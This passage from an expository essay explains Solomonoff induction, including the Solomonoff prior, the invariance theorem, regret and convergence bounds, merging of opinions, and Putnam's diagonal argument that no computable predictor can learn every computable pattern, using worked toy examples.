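# Computability and Approximation in Formal Theories of Inductive Inference

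## What is Solomonoff induction, and where does computation enter it?

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction. Given the first part of a sequence of observations, it assigns a probability to every way the sequence might continue. It treats each possible computer program as a hypothesis about what produced the data and gives more weight to shorter programs. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff circulated the idea in a 1960 report and published it in 1964. No algorithm can carry out the method exactly, however much time and memory it has, but mathematicians have proved strong guarantees for it. Researchers still dispute how much those guarantees mean for a reasoner limited to computable methods.

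Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, trace the project to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, whose course on probability Solomonoff attended in Chicago and whose inductive logic he hoped to improve on. Solomonoff (1964) published the first version in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*. He offered four models of induction, argued informally that three of them were equivalent, and admitted that "few rigorous results are presented". Leonid Levin, a student of the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, made the theory rigorous around 1970. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, builds on Levin's definitions, as nearly everyone now does.

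### Predicting one bit at a time

A reasoner sees a sequence of 0s and 1s, one bit at a time, and before each new bit states the probability that it will be 0 and the probability that it will be 1. A predictor is a rule that gives these probabilities after any finite sequence. Weather records and English text can be encoded as bits, and Solomonoff thought that almost all problems of induction could be put in this form.

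One standard way to build a predictor is to mix several hypotheses. Suppose a coin is either fair or has 1 on both sides, and the reasoner gives each hypothesis a weight of 1/2. Three 1s come up. The fair coin gave that result a probability of 1/8 and the rigged coin gave it a probability of 1, so by Bayes's rule the weights become 1/9 and 8/9. The probability of a fourth 1 is then 8/9 + (1/9 × 1/2), or 17/18. The general recipe takes a list of probability distributions $\mu_1, \mu_2, \ldots$ with positive weights $w_1, w_2, \ldots$ that sum to at most 1, and defines the Bayesian mixture

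$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\mu_i(x),$$

where $\mu_i(x)$ is the probability that hypothesis *i* gives to a sequence beginning with the string *x*. The prediction that the next bit is 1 is $\xi(x1)/\xi(x)$. Every term in the sum is at least zero, so $\xi(x)$ can never fall below $w_i\,\mu_i(x)$ for any hypothesis on the list. This property is called dominance, and the error bounds for Solomonoff induction rest on it.

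The recipe does not specify which hypotheses belong on the list or how to weight them. Bayesian statisticians usually leave both choices to the analyst's judgement. Solomonoff wanted one answer that would work for every problem, and he took it from the theory of computation.

### Machines, and programs that never finish

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary device with an endless tape, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. This device, now called a Turing machine, can apparently compute anything a person could compute by following a fixed procedure, a claim known as the Church-Turing thesis. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can read a coded description of any other machine and imitate it. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare a universal machine to an ordinary computer and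 the coded description to a program running on it.

The modern form of Solomonoff's theory uses a variant called a monotone machine. It reads its input and writes its output from left to right, and it cannot erase what it has written, so the output can only grow and may grow forever.

A program's output may also stop growing, which creates a problem for computability. The program can get caught in an endless calculation, and no algorithm can detect this in every case. Turing proved this by contradiction. If an algorithm could correctly report whether any program would finish on any input, a programmer could use it to write a program D. D would receive the text of a program and use the algorithm to check whether that program would finish when given its own text as input. D would then loop forever if the report was "finishes", and finish if the report was "runs forever". Given its own text,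 D would finish exactly when it did not finish, so no algorithm can solve the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will finish on a given input.

Because of this result, no algorithm can list exactly the programs that always deliver an answer, although an algorithm can list all programs by writing out every finite string of bits. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, give the example of LISP, whose interpreter runs any LISP program, including those that hang. If an algorithm is to list every computable hypothesis for a theory, its list must also include programs that hang.

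### Kolmogorov complexity and the Solomonoff prior

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed universal machine. Rathmanner and Hutter contrast a thousand 9s in a row, which a one-line loop can print, with a thousand random digits, which a program can print only by containing them. The second string is therefore far more complex. Solomonoff discovered the idea first, as a by-product of his work on induction, and Kolmogorov reached it independently a few years later while studying information and randomness. No algorithm can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, because a program shorter than the best one found may still be running, and there is no general way to tell whether it will ever output the string.

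The Solomonoff prior, written *M*, is easiest to picture as an experiment. Toss a fair coin endlessly and feed the results, as 0s and 1s, to a universal monotone machine. *M(x)* is the probability that the output begins with *x*. As a formula,

$$M(x) = \sum_{p} 2^{-|p|},$$

where |*p*| is the length of *p* in bits and the sum runs over the minimal programs for *x*. A program is minimal in this sense if it makes the machine print something that begins with *x* and would no longer do so without its last bit. The condition prevents double counting. Since each coin toss comes out right half the time, each extra bit in a program halves its contribution.

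Solomonoff's 1960 report used a cruder rule, which gave a string the weight $2^{-n}$ if its shortest description had *n* bits. Gács and Vitányi point out that these weights add up to infinity. There are $2^n$ strings of length *n*, so if each gets the weight $2^{-n}$, every length contributes 1 to the sum. Solomonoff fixed this with an artificial damping factor. The coin-tossing version avoids the problem because the probabilities of the machine's possible outputs add up to 1.

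The sum counts every program that prints *x*, so a string with many such programs gains over a string with one. In practice, the length of the shortest program largely determines the sum. That length is at least $-\log_2 M(x)$ and, by an inequality that Gács and Vitányi quote, exceeds it by at most twice the logarithm of the length. If the shortest program for a string has 1,000 bits, the gap is at most about 20 bits.

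### A machine with four programs

A real universal machine has infinitely many programs, and nobody can work out *M* for it by hand. A toy machine that responds to only four programs shows the mechanics. It prints nothing until it has read one of them to the end.

| Program | Length | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0s forever |
| 0010 | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever |
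| 00110 | 5 bits | 1/32 | four 0s, then 1s forever |
| 00111 | 5 bits | 1/32 | four 0s, then nothing more, though the machine keeps calculating |

Before any data arrive, *M*(0) is the sum of all four weights, 8/32. The reasoner then observes 0000, which rules out the alternating program. The other three remain, so *M*(0000) = 4/32 + 1/32 + 1/32 = 6/32. Of these, only the first program continues with a 0, so *M*(00000) = 4/32, and only the third continues with a 1, so *M*(00001) = 1/32. Dividing by *M*(0000), the reasoner predicts a 0 with probability 4/6 and a 1 with probability 1/6.

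If the fifth bit is a 0, only the first program still fits the data, and the toy machine gives probability 1 to 0s from then on. On a real universal machine, the probability of another 0 approaches 1 but never reaches it, because infinitely many programs that eventually switch to 1s, for example after a thousand 0s, still fit the data.

The two probabilities, 4/6 and 1/6, add up to only 5/6. The missing sixth belongs to the last program, which printed four 0s and then nothing more. *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (Solomonoff, 2003) explains the shortfall in the same way, saying that the machine prints part of the string and then goes on calculating without printing anything else. *M* is therefore a semimeasure, which is like a probability distribution except that the probabilities of a string's continuations may sum to less than the string's own probability.

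Many Bayesians find this hard to accept. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, recalls the classic argument that someone whose degrees of belief break the probability axioms will accept a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. Solomonoff's own remedy was normalisation, which rescales the predictions at every step so that they sum to 1. The normalised prior *M′* starts at 1 for the empty string and then follows the rule

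$$M'(x0) = M'(x)\cdot\frac{M(x0)}{M(x0)+M(x1)},$$

and likewise for *x*1. In the example the predictions become 4/5 and 1/5. There are other ways to rescale, but Solomonoff favoured this one because it keeps *M′* as large as possible relative to *M*, which tightens the error bound.

One can also leave the gap and interpret it as the probability that the sequence ends. Sterkenburg doubts this reading because, if the sequence really could end, the ending could be encoded in the bits like everything else. He regards the semimeasure as mainly a formal device, accepted so that an algorithm can list the hypotheses. I think the toy machine supports his view.

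 The missing sixth traces back to a program that no general test could have weeded out in advance.

Normalisation also makes the probabilities less computable, which matters when the programs' outputs aren't known beforehand and the probabilities have to be estimated. The natural procedure is to run all the programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and to add a program's weight to the estimate of *M(x)* once it has printed *x*. Suppose the third program is the quickest. At first the estimates of *M*(0000) and *M*(00001) are both 1/32, so the estimated probability of a fifth 0 is zero. Then the first program prints its 0s, the estimate of *M*(0000) rises to 5/32, and the estimated probability rises to 4/5. Finally the last program prints its four 0s, and the estimated probability falls to 4/6.

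The estimates of *M* only increased. *M* is lower semicomputable, which means that an algorithm can approach it from below, but with no bound on the remaining error. The prediction, a ratio of two increasing estimates, rose and then fell. Predictions from *M* are only limit computable, so their estimates eventually settle but may rise and fall before then. Sterkenburg notes that the normalised prior is also only limit computable. The person running the procedure cannot tell when the estimates have settled. The last program might still print a fifth 0, and ruling that out in general would require solving the halting problem.

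### How much depends on the machine

If we swap two entries in the table, so that 000 codes for "four 0s, then 1s forever" and 00110 for "0s forever", the reasoner now expects a 1 after 0000 with probability 4/6, even though the data are the same. Neth makes this point with short Python programs. On a "natural" machine, a string of 0s is simpler than a string that switches to 1s. On a "gruesome" machine, the reverse is true, and the definition of *M* gives no reason to prefer the natural machine.

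The standard reply is the invariance theorem. If *U* and *V* are suitable universal machines, some fixed string *r* makes *U* behave like *V* on whatever input follows. In programming terms, *r* is an interpreter for *V*'s language written in *U*'s. Any program *p* for *V* therefore works on *U* as *rp*, which is |*r*| bits longer. So for every object, Kolmogorov complexity on *U* exceeds that on *V* by at most |*r*|, and $M_U(x)$ is at least $2^{-|r|}$ times $M_V(x)$. On the swapped toy machines, the lengths of the affected programs differ by two bits, so the priors never differ by more than a factor of four.

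The word "suitable" is needed because the theorem fails for some universal machines. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) describes one that requires its programs in unary notation, as a row of 1s whose length encodes the program. It can imitate every other machine, but the extra program length needed to do so grows with the length of the original program.

For suitable machines the constant is fixed, but it need not be small. In a 1965 passage quoted by Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, Kolmogorov hoped that reasonable machines would disagree by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, so that one could speak of the complexity of *War and Peace* almost without ambiguity. That standard is fair for a novel but less comforting for a prior probability, where a difference of 100 bits is a factor of about $10^{30}$. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency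 Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) notes that the constant can be arbitrarily large in practice and can swamp the complexity of short strings. Sterkenburg's version of the worry is that agreement depends on whether the machines or the sequence is fixed first. If two machines are fixed first, their complexities per bit agree as the sequence grows, but once a sequence is fixed, someone can choose two machines that disagree about it by any amount.

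Several people have looked for a universal machine that is a less arbitrary choice than the others. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest that the assembly language of a simple processor is close to unbiased, because if a language were rigged to print some complex string with a short program, a compiler for it would have to spell out the string, which would expose the bias. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers requiring the chosen machine to have a short compiler on a reference machine, but notes that this only moves the choice to the reference machine. Averaging over machines does not help much either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) puts a prior over universal machines and finds that the result belongs to the same class of priors as before, so the arbitrariness reappears in the choice of weights.

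Solomonoff came to see the prior's dependence on the choice of universal machine as useful, because researchers can build what they know about a problem into the machine as short instructions. This is sensible, but it gives up on a prior that is independent of anyone's judgement. Most theorists instead prove only what holds for every universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes this as the normal practice of the field. The objection does not apply to such results, but they do not determine what to expect after ten observations.

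### Three places where computation enters

Computational restrictions can apply to the source of the data, the reasoner, or the time the reasoner takes. Distinguishing these restrictions matters throughout the subject, because a guarantee that holds under one may fail under another.

Restricting the source means assuming something about the world, that some computable probability distribution generates the data. This assumption is broad and allows for chance. Gács and Vitányi give the example of a sequence whose even-numbered bits are the binary digits of π and whose odd-numbered bits are random. An algorithm can calculate the correct probabilities for this source, though not the random bits themselves, and the predictions from *M* approach those probabilities. But Sterkenburg compares the assumption to the thesis that nature itself is computable, which he finds hard to evaluate. He quotes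 the statistician Mark Schervish, who remarked that nature is not, as far as he knows, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians".

Requiring the reasoner to be an algorithm restricts the prediction method, not the source of the data. A machine must be able to compute each prediction to any requested precision. *M* fails this test even when the source produces only 0s. No algorithm can learn to predict every sequence that an algorithm can generate, and Hilary Putnam used this fact against Carnap in 1963. Gács and Vitányi regard some mismatch between sources and predictors as normal. They observe that when the sources come from a certain complexity class, a successful predictor typically cannot belong to the same class.

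A computable method can still be too slow to use. If it needs $2^{1000}$ steps for each bit, no one will ever see its first prediction. *M* does not account for running time, so two programs of equal length that print the same data receive the same weight, even if one finishes at once and the other takes longer than the age of the universe. Levin proposed a measure of complexity that includes time by adding the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. Under this measure, a program that takes $2^{1000}$ steps is treated as if it were 1,000 bits longer.

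## What can be proved about prediction if computation is free?

Theorists usually score a predictor by log loss. A predictor that gave probability *q* to the bit that came next has a loss of $-\log_2 q$ on that bit, which is 1 bit when *q* is 1/2 and 0 when *q* is 1. The regret of one predictor relative to another is the first one's total loss minus the second one's. A Bayesian mixture has bounded regret relative to every predictor in it, on every sequence, and the proof takes only a few lines.

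### The regret bound

Take any string $x = x_1 \ldots x_n$ and any hypothesis $\mu_i$ in the mixture. The probability that $\mu_i$ gives to each bit is a fraction, $\mu_i(x_1 \ldots x_t)/\mu_i(x_1 \ldots x_{t-1})$. If we multiply these fractions together, each numerator cancels the next denominator and only $\mu_i(x)$ remains. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the total loss is

$$L_i(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} -\log_2 \mu_i(x_t \mid x_1 \ldots x_{t-1}) = -\log_2 \mu_i(x).$$

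The same holds for the mixture $\xi$. By dominance, $\xi(x)$ is at least $w_i\,\mu_i(x)$, and therefore

$$L_\xi(x) - L_i(x) = \log_2 \frac{\mu_i(x)}{\xi(x)} \le \log_2 \frac{1}{w_i} = -\log_2 w_i.$$

Sterkenburg gives this proof in one line. It uses only dominance and assumes nothing about where *x* came from.

The fair coin and the coin with 1 on both sides, each with weight 1/2, show how tight the bound is. The mixture gives 111 a probability of 9/16, so its total loss after three 1s is 0.83 bits, while the two-sided coin's loss is 0. The mixture's loss stays below 1 bit however many 1s follow. If a 0 then turns up, it rules out the coin with 1 on both sides, and the mixture's total loss is exactly 1 bit more than the fair coin's.

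Suppose a 100-bit program prints the data *x*. This program alone contributes at least $2^{-100}$ to *M(x)*, where *M* is the Solomonoff prior, so the total log loss is at most 100 bits. *M* loses at least 1 bit each time it gives the true next bit a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most 100 times, however long the sequence is. A probability of 0.9 or less adds at least 0.152 bits of loss, so that can happen at most 657 times. The bound also covers the loss from the probability that *M* assigns to programs that stop printing.

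Hutter points out in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* that no method can improve on such error bounds in general. For example, there are eight sequences that begin with any three bits and continue with 0s forever. If each has a weight of 1/8, the bound allows three wrong guesses. Whatever someone guesses for the first three bits, one of the eight sequences makes every guess wrong, so no method can guarantee fewer than three errors.

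Sterkenburg notes that the mixture's predictions do not always converge to the truth on a sequence where those of some predictor in the mixture do. A predictor can converge so slowly that its total loss grows without bound, and the mixture's total loss can then stay within a constant of the predictor's even though the mixture still makes occasional bad predictions. This problem does not arise when a program prints the data, because the total loss is then finite.

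### Sources that involve chance

If the source is a coin that lands on 1 a third of the time, the best anyone can do is to give the right probabilities. Solomonoff's convergence theorem limits how far the probabilities from *M* can stray from the right ones. Suppose that a computable distribution $\mu$ generates the data and that *k* bits suffice to describe $\mu$ to the universal machine. Then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}_\mu\Big[\big(M(1 \mid x_1 \ldots x_{t-1}) - \mu(1 \mid x_1 \ldots x_{t-1})\big)^2\Big] \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,k \ln 2 \approx 0.35\,k,$$

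where $\mathbf{E}_\mu$ is the average over the sequences that $\mu$ might generate. The factor of one half is in Solomonoff's own version. Rathmanner and Hutter give $K(\mu)\ln 2$ plus a constant, without the half, because they add the squared errors for both symbols and Solomonoff counts the error for one.

The proof starts from the regret bound. For every computable $\mu$ there is a monotone machine that turns random input bits into output with distribution $\mu$, and *k* bits make the universal machine simulate it. So *M(x)* is at least $2^{-k}\mu(x)$, and the regret of *M* relative to $\mu$ is at most *k* bits on any sequence, and therefore on average. In natural logarithms, this bound is $k \ln 2$. The average regret is a sum of one term per step, the relative entropy between the two predictions, and each term is at least twice the squared difference in the formula. Dividing by two gives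 the theorem.

With *k* = 100, the expected squared errors add up to at most 34.7, so the expected number of steps at which *M* is wrong by more than 0.1 is at most 3,466. By a formula of Hutter's, the chance of more than 34,660 such steps is less than one in ten. Because the sum over all steps is finite, the error shrinks to zero with $\mu$-probability 1.

These are averages, and the error in a single run can be much larger. In the mixture of the fair and the rigged coin, the bound on the expected total squared error is 0.35. If the fair coin generates the data, one run in 1,024 begins with ten 1s, and the squared errors over those ten flips add up to about 2. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013), which extends the theorem to countably many symbols, uses the same pair of hypotheses to discuss bounds that hold with high probability. Convergence with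 probability 1 can also fail on exceptional sequences. *On semimeasures predicting Martin-Löf random sequences* constructs a different predictor, without universal dominance, that converges on every sequence that passes all the standard algorithmic tests of randomness for $\mu$.

### When mistakes have different costs

People often predict in order to act, and log loss may be a poor measure of how much a mistake harms them. Hutter's example is someone who chooses between an umbrella and sunglasses. Taking the umbrella gives a loss of 0.1 in the sun and 0.3 in the rain, while taking the sunglasses gives a loss of 0 in the sun and 1 in the rain. The umbrella therefore has the lower expected loss whenever the probability of rain exceeds 1/8. Someone who doesn't know the true distribution $\mu$ can apply this rule using the mixture's probability of rain in place of $\mu$'s.

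Let $L_\mu$ and $L_\xi$ be the expected total losses of these two people. Hutter (2001), in *General Loss Bounds for Universal Sequence Prediction*, proved that

$$0 \le L_\xi - L_\mu \le H + \sqrt{4 L_\mu H + H^2}, \qquad H \le \ln \frac{1}{w_\mu},$$

where *H* is the relative entropy from the convergence proof, summed over all steps. He first showed that at each step the second person's expected loss is at most $(1+A)$ times the first person's plus $(1+B)$ times the relative entropy, for any positive *A* with $B = A/4 + 1/A$. Then he added up the steps and chose the *A* that makes the bound smallest.

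With a weight of $2^{-100}$, *H* is at most 69.3. If the informed person loses nothing, the other loses at most 139. If the informed person loses 10,000, the other loses at most 1,736 more, or about 17%. If the informed person loses a million, the other loses at most 16,721 more, which is under 2%. The excess grows no faster than the square root of the informed person's loss, so the two people's average losses per step converge.

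The theorem requires only that the loss function's values lie in a fixed range, which Hutter rescales to run from 0 to 1. The function may change from step to step and depend on the history. Hutter also assumes that actions don't affect the data, so the theorem covers a decision about whether to carry an umbrella, which doesn't change the weather, but not a large investor's trades, which may well change prices.

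### Two reasoners with different priors

The results so far concern the next bit. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about the whole future, including claims such as "no 0 will ever appear again". The theorem uses total variation distance to measure disagreement between two distributions, which *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) defines as the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event.

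Suppose that *P* generates the data and a reasoner forecasts with *Q*. The theorem requires *P* to be absolutely continuous with respect to *Q*, meaning that every event with probability zero under *Q* also has probability zero under *P*. Then, with *P*-probability 1, the total variation distance between the forecasts of the entire future from *P* and *Q* goes to zero as the data come in. *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) describes two priors that meet the condition as agreeing on which events are possible. QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* adds that if the condition holds in both directions, the forecasts merge with probability 1 under both priors.

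Absolute continuity requires more than giving every finite string a positive probability. Suppose one person is certain that a coin is fair and another is certain that it lands on 1 three times in five. Both give every finite string a positive probability, but the event "in the long run, half the tosses are 1s" has probability 1 for the first person and 0 for the second, and they will disagree forever. A weaker condition is unlikely to suffice, since *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for merging.

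Any two Solomonoff priors on suitable universal machines satisfy it, for the same reason the invariance theorem holds. If an interpreter *r* makes machine *U* behave like machine *V*, the prior on *U* gives every event at least $2^{-|r|}$ times its probability under the prior on *V*. An event with probability zero on *U* therefore has probability zero on *V*, and an interpreter in the other direction gives the converse. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, identify this kind of dominance as the key to the convergence results.

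The same reasoning applies to *M* and any computable source. Rathmanner and Hutter apply it to a classic puzzle about confirmation. If a computable source never produces a non-black raven, the probability that *M* assigns to "all ravens that appear will be black" approaches 1, with probability 1 under that source.

However, *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) describes a Bayesian interpretation in which the merging theorem shows only that one forecaster assigns probability 1 to the two forecasts converging. Sterkenburg reports that for any pair of Solomonoff predictors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. He also finds merging harder to interpret for semimeasures than for ordinary probabilities. Computable approximations to the priors need not merge.

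### What the proofs never ask for

The proofs require a list of hypotheses and a positive weight for each. Hutter remarks that for his bounds dominance "is all we need", with one exception in a later proof. The mixture does not have to be computable. The list can be any countable class but no larger, because positive weights with a finite sum can cover only countably many hypotheses. For smooth continuous families, such as coins of every possible bias, Hutter's bound grows with the logarithm of the number of observations.

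Computability matters little here. No algorithm can produce the sequence whose *n*th bit records whether the *n*th program finishes, but a mixture can still give that sequence weight 1/2, with 1/4 each for the fair coin and the rigged coin. On this sequence the mixture's total loss is at most 1 bit, by the same proof as before, even though no algorithm can compute the mixture's predictions. The same inequality gives the guarantee for a mixture of two ordinary coins, which anyone can compute by hand.

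The quantity $-\log_2 w_i$ is the penalty, in bits, for not knowing in advance that hypothesis *i* is the right one to follow. Computability affects which hypotheses go on the list, how program length sets their weights, and whether anyone can obtain the predictions. Once the list and the weights are fixed, computability has no effect on the penalty, and in this exact sense the information-theoretic part of the theory is separate from computation.

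The separation also weakens the case for *M* in particular. A mixture over all computable distributions has the same kind of guarantee, and it is a probability distribution with no missing probability. Sterkenburg asks why we shouldn't be satisfied with this simpler mixture if computability no longer matters. Rathmanner and Hutter defend *M* as a gold standard for practical methods, but the bounds alone are no reason to prefer it to the simpler mixture.

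### Early predictions and data from outside the class

A limit on total loss doesn't determine when the losses occur. If a 100-bit program generates the data, the bound permits *M* to give each of the first 100 bits a probability of one half. It also permits a long run of good predictions followed by a bad one, as when a source prints a thousand 0s and then switches to 1s. If *M* is defined with another universal machine that needs a 400-bit interpreter to run the same program, the bound allows 500 bits at probability one half instead of 100.

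More precise results exist for particular cases. Rathmanner and Hutter quote a theorem that, after many observations of a computable sequence, *M*'s probability for the true *n*th bit falls short of 1 by roughly $2^{-K(n)}$, up to a factor that depends on the sequence, where *K(n)* is the complexity of the number *n*. One odd consequence is that *M* gives a 0 a higher probability after 1,000,000 1s in a row than after 982,093, because a million is easier to describe, though both probabilities are tiny.

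They also give a bound on future errors that accounts for the data already seen. Suppose a source repeats one image with a complexity of a million bits. The original bound allows about a million errors. After one full copy, a short program can produce the rest by copying, so the bound on the remaining errors falls to a small constant. But the reasoner has no general way to know that the source will keep repeating the image.

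If the source is outside the class, the convergence theorem no longer applies directly, but the regret bound does, because it requires no assumptions about the source. This is sometimes enough to show that *M* predicts well. For example, a coin's bias may be an uncomputable number, but Laplace's rule, which gives a 1 the probability $(s+1)/(s+f+2)$ after *s* 1s and *f* 0s, is easy to compute, and its estimates approach the true bias. The total loss of *M* exceeds that of Laplace's rule by at most a constant, so Rathmanner and Hutter conclude that *M* predicts this coin well too. If the total relative entropy between the true source and some distribution in the class never exceeds a constant *c*, Hutter's bounds still hold with *c* added to $\ln(1/w)$.

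The other extreme is the sequence in which each bit is the one to which *M* assigns the lower probability. On this sequence *M* loses at least 1 bit at every step, so it does no better than always predicting one half. The regret bound still holds, so any computable predictor with a *k*-bit description loses at least *n* − *k* bits over the first *n* steps, at most *k* fewer than always predicting one half would lose.

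## Can a computable method learn every computable pattern?

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that no computable method can learn every computable pattern, and he used the result as an objection to Carnap's inductive logic. Carnap wanted to define how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis as a number calculated from the evidence by fixed rules. He assigned a probability to every possible set of observations in advance, then conditioned on the actual observations. In the simplest case, the observations record whether each object in a series has some property, such as being red, so they form a sequence of 1s and 0s, and Carnap's rules amount to a predictor.

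Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, finds two demands on a predictor in Putnam's argument. First, it should detect every computable pattern. If an algorithm generates the sequence, the probability the predictor assigns to the correct next bit should eventually stay above one half. Second, it should be computable, since otherwise nobody could follow it. Putnam thought the first demand was fair because working scientists would sooner or later notice any such pattern. His example was a series in which the prime-numbered positions are red.

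### Building a sequence that defeats a predictor

For any computable predictor *p*, a programmer can write a program that runs *p* before each bit and prints whichever bit *p* gives the lower probability. The program then adds that bit to *p*'s input and repeats the procedure. The resulting sequence is computable because *p* is, but *p* never gives the next bit a probability above one half, so it fails to detect the pattern. Its log loss is at least 1 bit at every step, while a predictor that used the program to compute each bit would have zero loss.

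This proof has a small gap, because an algorithm can compute *p* only to some requested precision and so can't always tell whether a probability is exactly one half. The program can instead estimate each probability with an error below 0.01 and print the bit with the lower estimate. Then *p* never gives the next bit a probability above 0.51, so it still loses at least 0.97 bits per step.

This is a diagonal argument, like Turing's proof about the halting problem. The sequence that defeats a predictor can be very simple. For example, under Laplace's rule of succession, the probability that the next bit is 1 after *k* 1s in *n* bits is (*k*+1)/(*n*+2). The program prints the bit with the lower probability under this rule, or 0 if the probabilities are equal.

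| Bits so far | Probability of a 1 | Bit printed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 01010 | 3/7 | 1 |

The result is the infinite sequence 010101.... Laplace's rule counts the 1s and ignores their order, so it never beats chance on this sequence. Its total log loss over the first 100 bits is 103 bits, slightly worse than the 100 bits from assigning probability one half to each bit.

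An obvious fix is to count separately what follows a 0 and what follows a 1. The new rule quickly learns the alternating sequence, but it fails on another sequence built by the same procedure, 001 followed by endless repetitions of 0011. A rule that looks at the last two bits would learn this sequence but fail on another.

### Carnap's reply and Putnam's alternative

Carnap replied that he would only consider laws of finite span, in which the next bit depends on a fixed number of preceding bits and not on its position in the sequence. He wrote that no physicist would seriously consider a law like the one about primes. This restriction avoids the theorem. A computable mixture of rules that depend on the last bit, the last two bits, the last three bits and so on can learn every pattern of finite span, and the sequence that defeats the mixture is not one of those patterns. But the restriction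 also excludes patterns like the primes, which Putnam thought any adequate method should be able to find.

Putnam believed that scientists do better than Carnap's rules because they invent theories. In the method he preferred, people propose hypotheses over time, and the reasoner uses the earliest proposal that fits all the data so far. If anyone proposes the true computable hypothesis, the reasoner will eventually adopt and keep it. Putnam objected that Carnap's programme implied that "Science could in principle be done by a moron (or an electronic computer)".

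In 1994, the philosophers Kelly, Juhl and Glymour pointed out a weakness in this comparison. Putnam's method relies on proposals from outside, and no algorithm can supply a stream of them that includes every computable hypothesis and leaves out the programs that hang. If Putnam's scientist may consult such a stream, Carnap's should be allowed to as well. Sterkenburg adds that a Bayesian mixture also learns any true hypothesis on its list, wherever the list comes from. Putnam was therefore right that Carnap's methods cannot meet both demands, but wrong to treat this as a defect of only those methods.

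### A class with a best member

The Solomonoff prior *M* detects every computable pattern, so it cannot be computable. But it is lower semicomputable. Levin's framework achieves this intermediate level of computability by widening the class of hypotheses until the diagonal argument no longer applies within it.

The same argument is easier to follow with functions on whole numbers. Suppose an algorithm could list all the computable functions that always return an answer, as $f_1, f_2, \ldots$. The function $g(n) = f_n(n) + 1$ would then be computable and always return an answer. But it would differ from $f_1$ at 1, from $f_2$ at 2, and so on, so it would be missing from the list. An algorithm can, however, list all computable functions, including those that return no answer for some inputs, by writing out all programs. If $g$ is defined from this longer list, it is on the list, say as $f_i$,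 but the calculation of $f_i(i)$ never ends, so there is no contradiction.

For probabilities, the wider class consists of all lower semicomputable semimeasures. An algorithm can list these semimeasures, whereas no algorithm can list exactly the computable probability distributions. A mixture over the whole list, with suitable weights, is itself lower semicomputable, so it belongs to the class, and it dominates every member. *M* is a mixture of this kind. Per Martin-Löf used the same method in 1966 to define random sequences, by taking all the lower semicomputable tests of randomness and finding one among them that covers the rest.

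If this class contained exactly the possible prediction methods, *M* would be a universal learner after all, because its regret relative to every member is bounded. Sterkenburg compares this hope to Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can show in advance that induction will succeed, and tried to show instead that it succeeds if any method does.

### Why the escape fails for prediction

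A predictor has to give the probability of the next bit, and on the four-program machine the estimates of that probability rose and fell. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no algorithm can avoid the falls, using a construction close to Putnam's original one.

Assume that some algorithm can approach every prediction of *M* from below. Whenever *M* gives a bit a probability above one half, the algorithm will then confirm this in a finite time, because its estimates never fall and must at some point pass one half. A program can use these confirmations to build a sequence:

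1. For each of the strings 1, 11, 111 and so on, estimate the probability that another 1 follows, running all the estimates in parallel. *M* learns the sequence of endless 1s, so the search must find a string for which the probability exceeds one half. Print that string, then a 0.
2. Search again among the strings that add more 1s after this 0. *M* would also learn the sequence that continues with 1s forever, so this search succeeds too. Print the 1s it finds, then another 0.
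3. Repeat the second step forever.

The sequence is computable, but *M* gives each of these 0s a probability below one half. There are infinitely many of them, so the total loss of *M* is infinite. This contradicts the regret bound, which keeps the loss of *M* finite on every computable sequence, so the assumption must be false.

The first proof of this fact, in Leike and Hutter's *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), starts from a known sequence in which every second bit copies the bit before it, yet *M* never fully learns to predict the copies. The sequence is uncomputable, so this does not contradict the guarantee for *M*. If an algorithm could approximate the predictions of *M* from below, an algorithm could also approximate from below a semimeasure that follows *M* on the odd-numbered bits and copies each of them with certainty. *M* would dominate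 this semimeasure and would therefore learn to predict the copies, which contradicts the example.

One could relax the standard again and count every limit computable predictor as a method. The predictions of *M* would qualify, but neither *M* nor any other method would be the best in this class. An algorithm with access to a device that solves the halting problem could compute every limit computable prediction to any precision. With that device, the program from the original diagonal argument can run any limit computable predictor and print the less likely bit each time. The resulting sequence is limit computable, so another predictor in the class predicts it perfectly. Stronger devices lead to larger classes with the same problem, and Sterkenburg concludes that the strategy cannot work at any level.

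It is questionable whether limit computable predictors should be called methods. Anyone who acts on the estimates must stop calculating at some point, and a computable rule for stopping produces a computable predictor, so Putnam's theorem applies to it.

### How far from computable?

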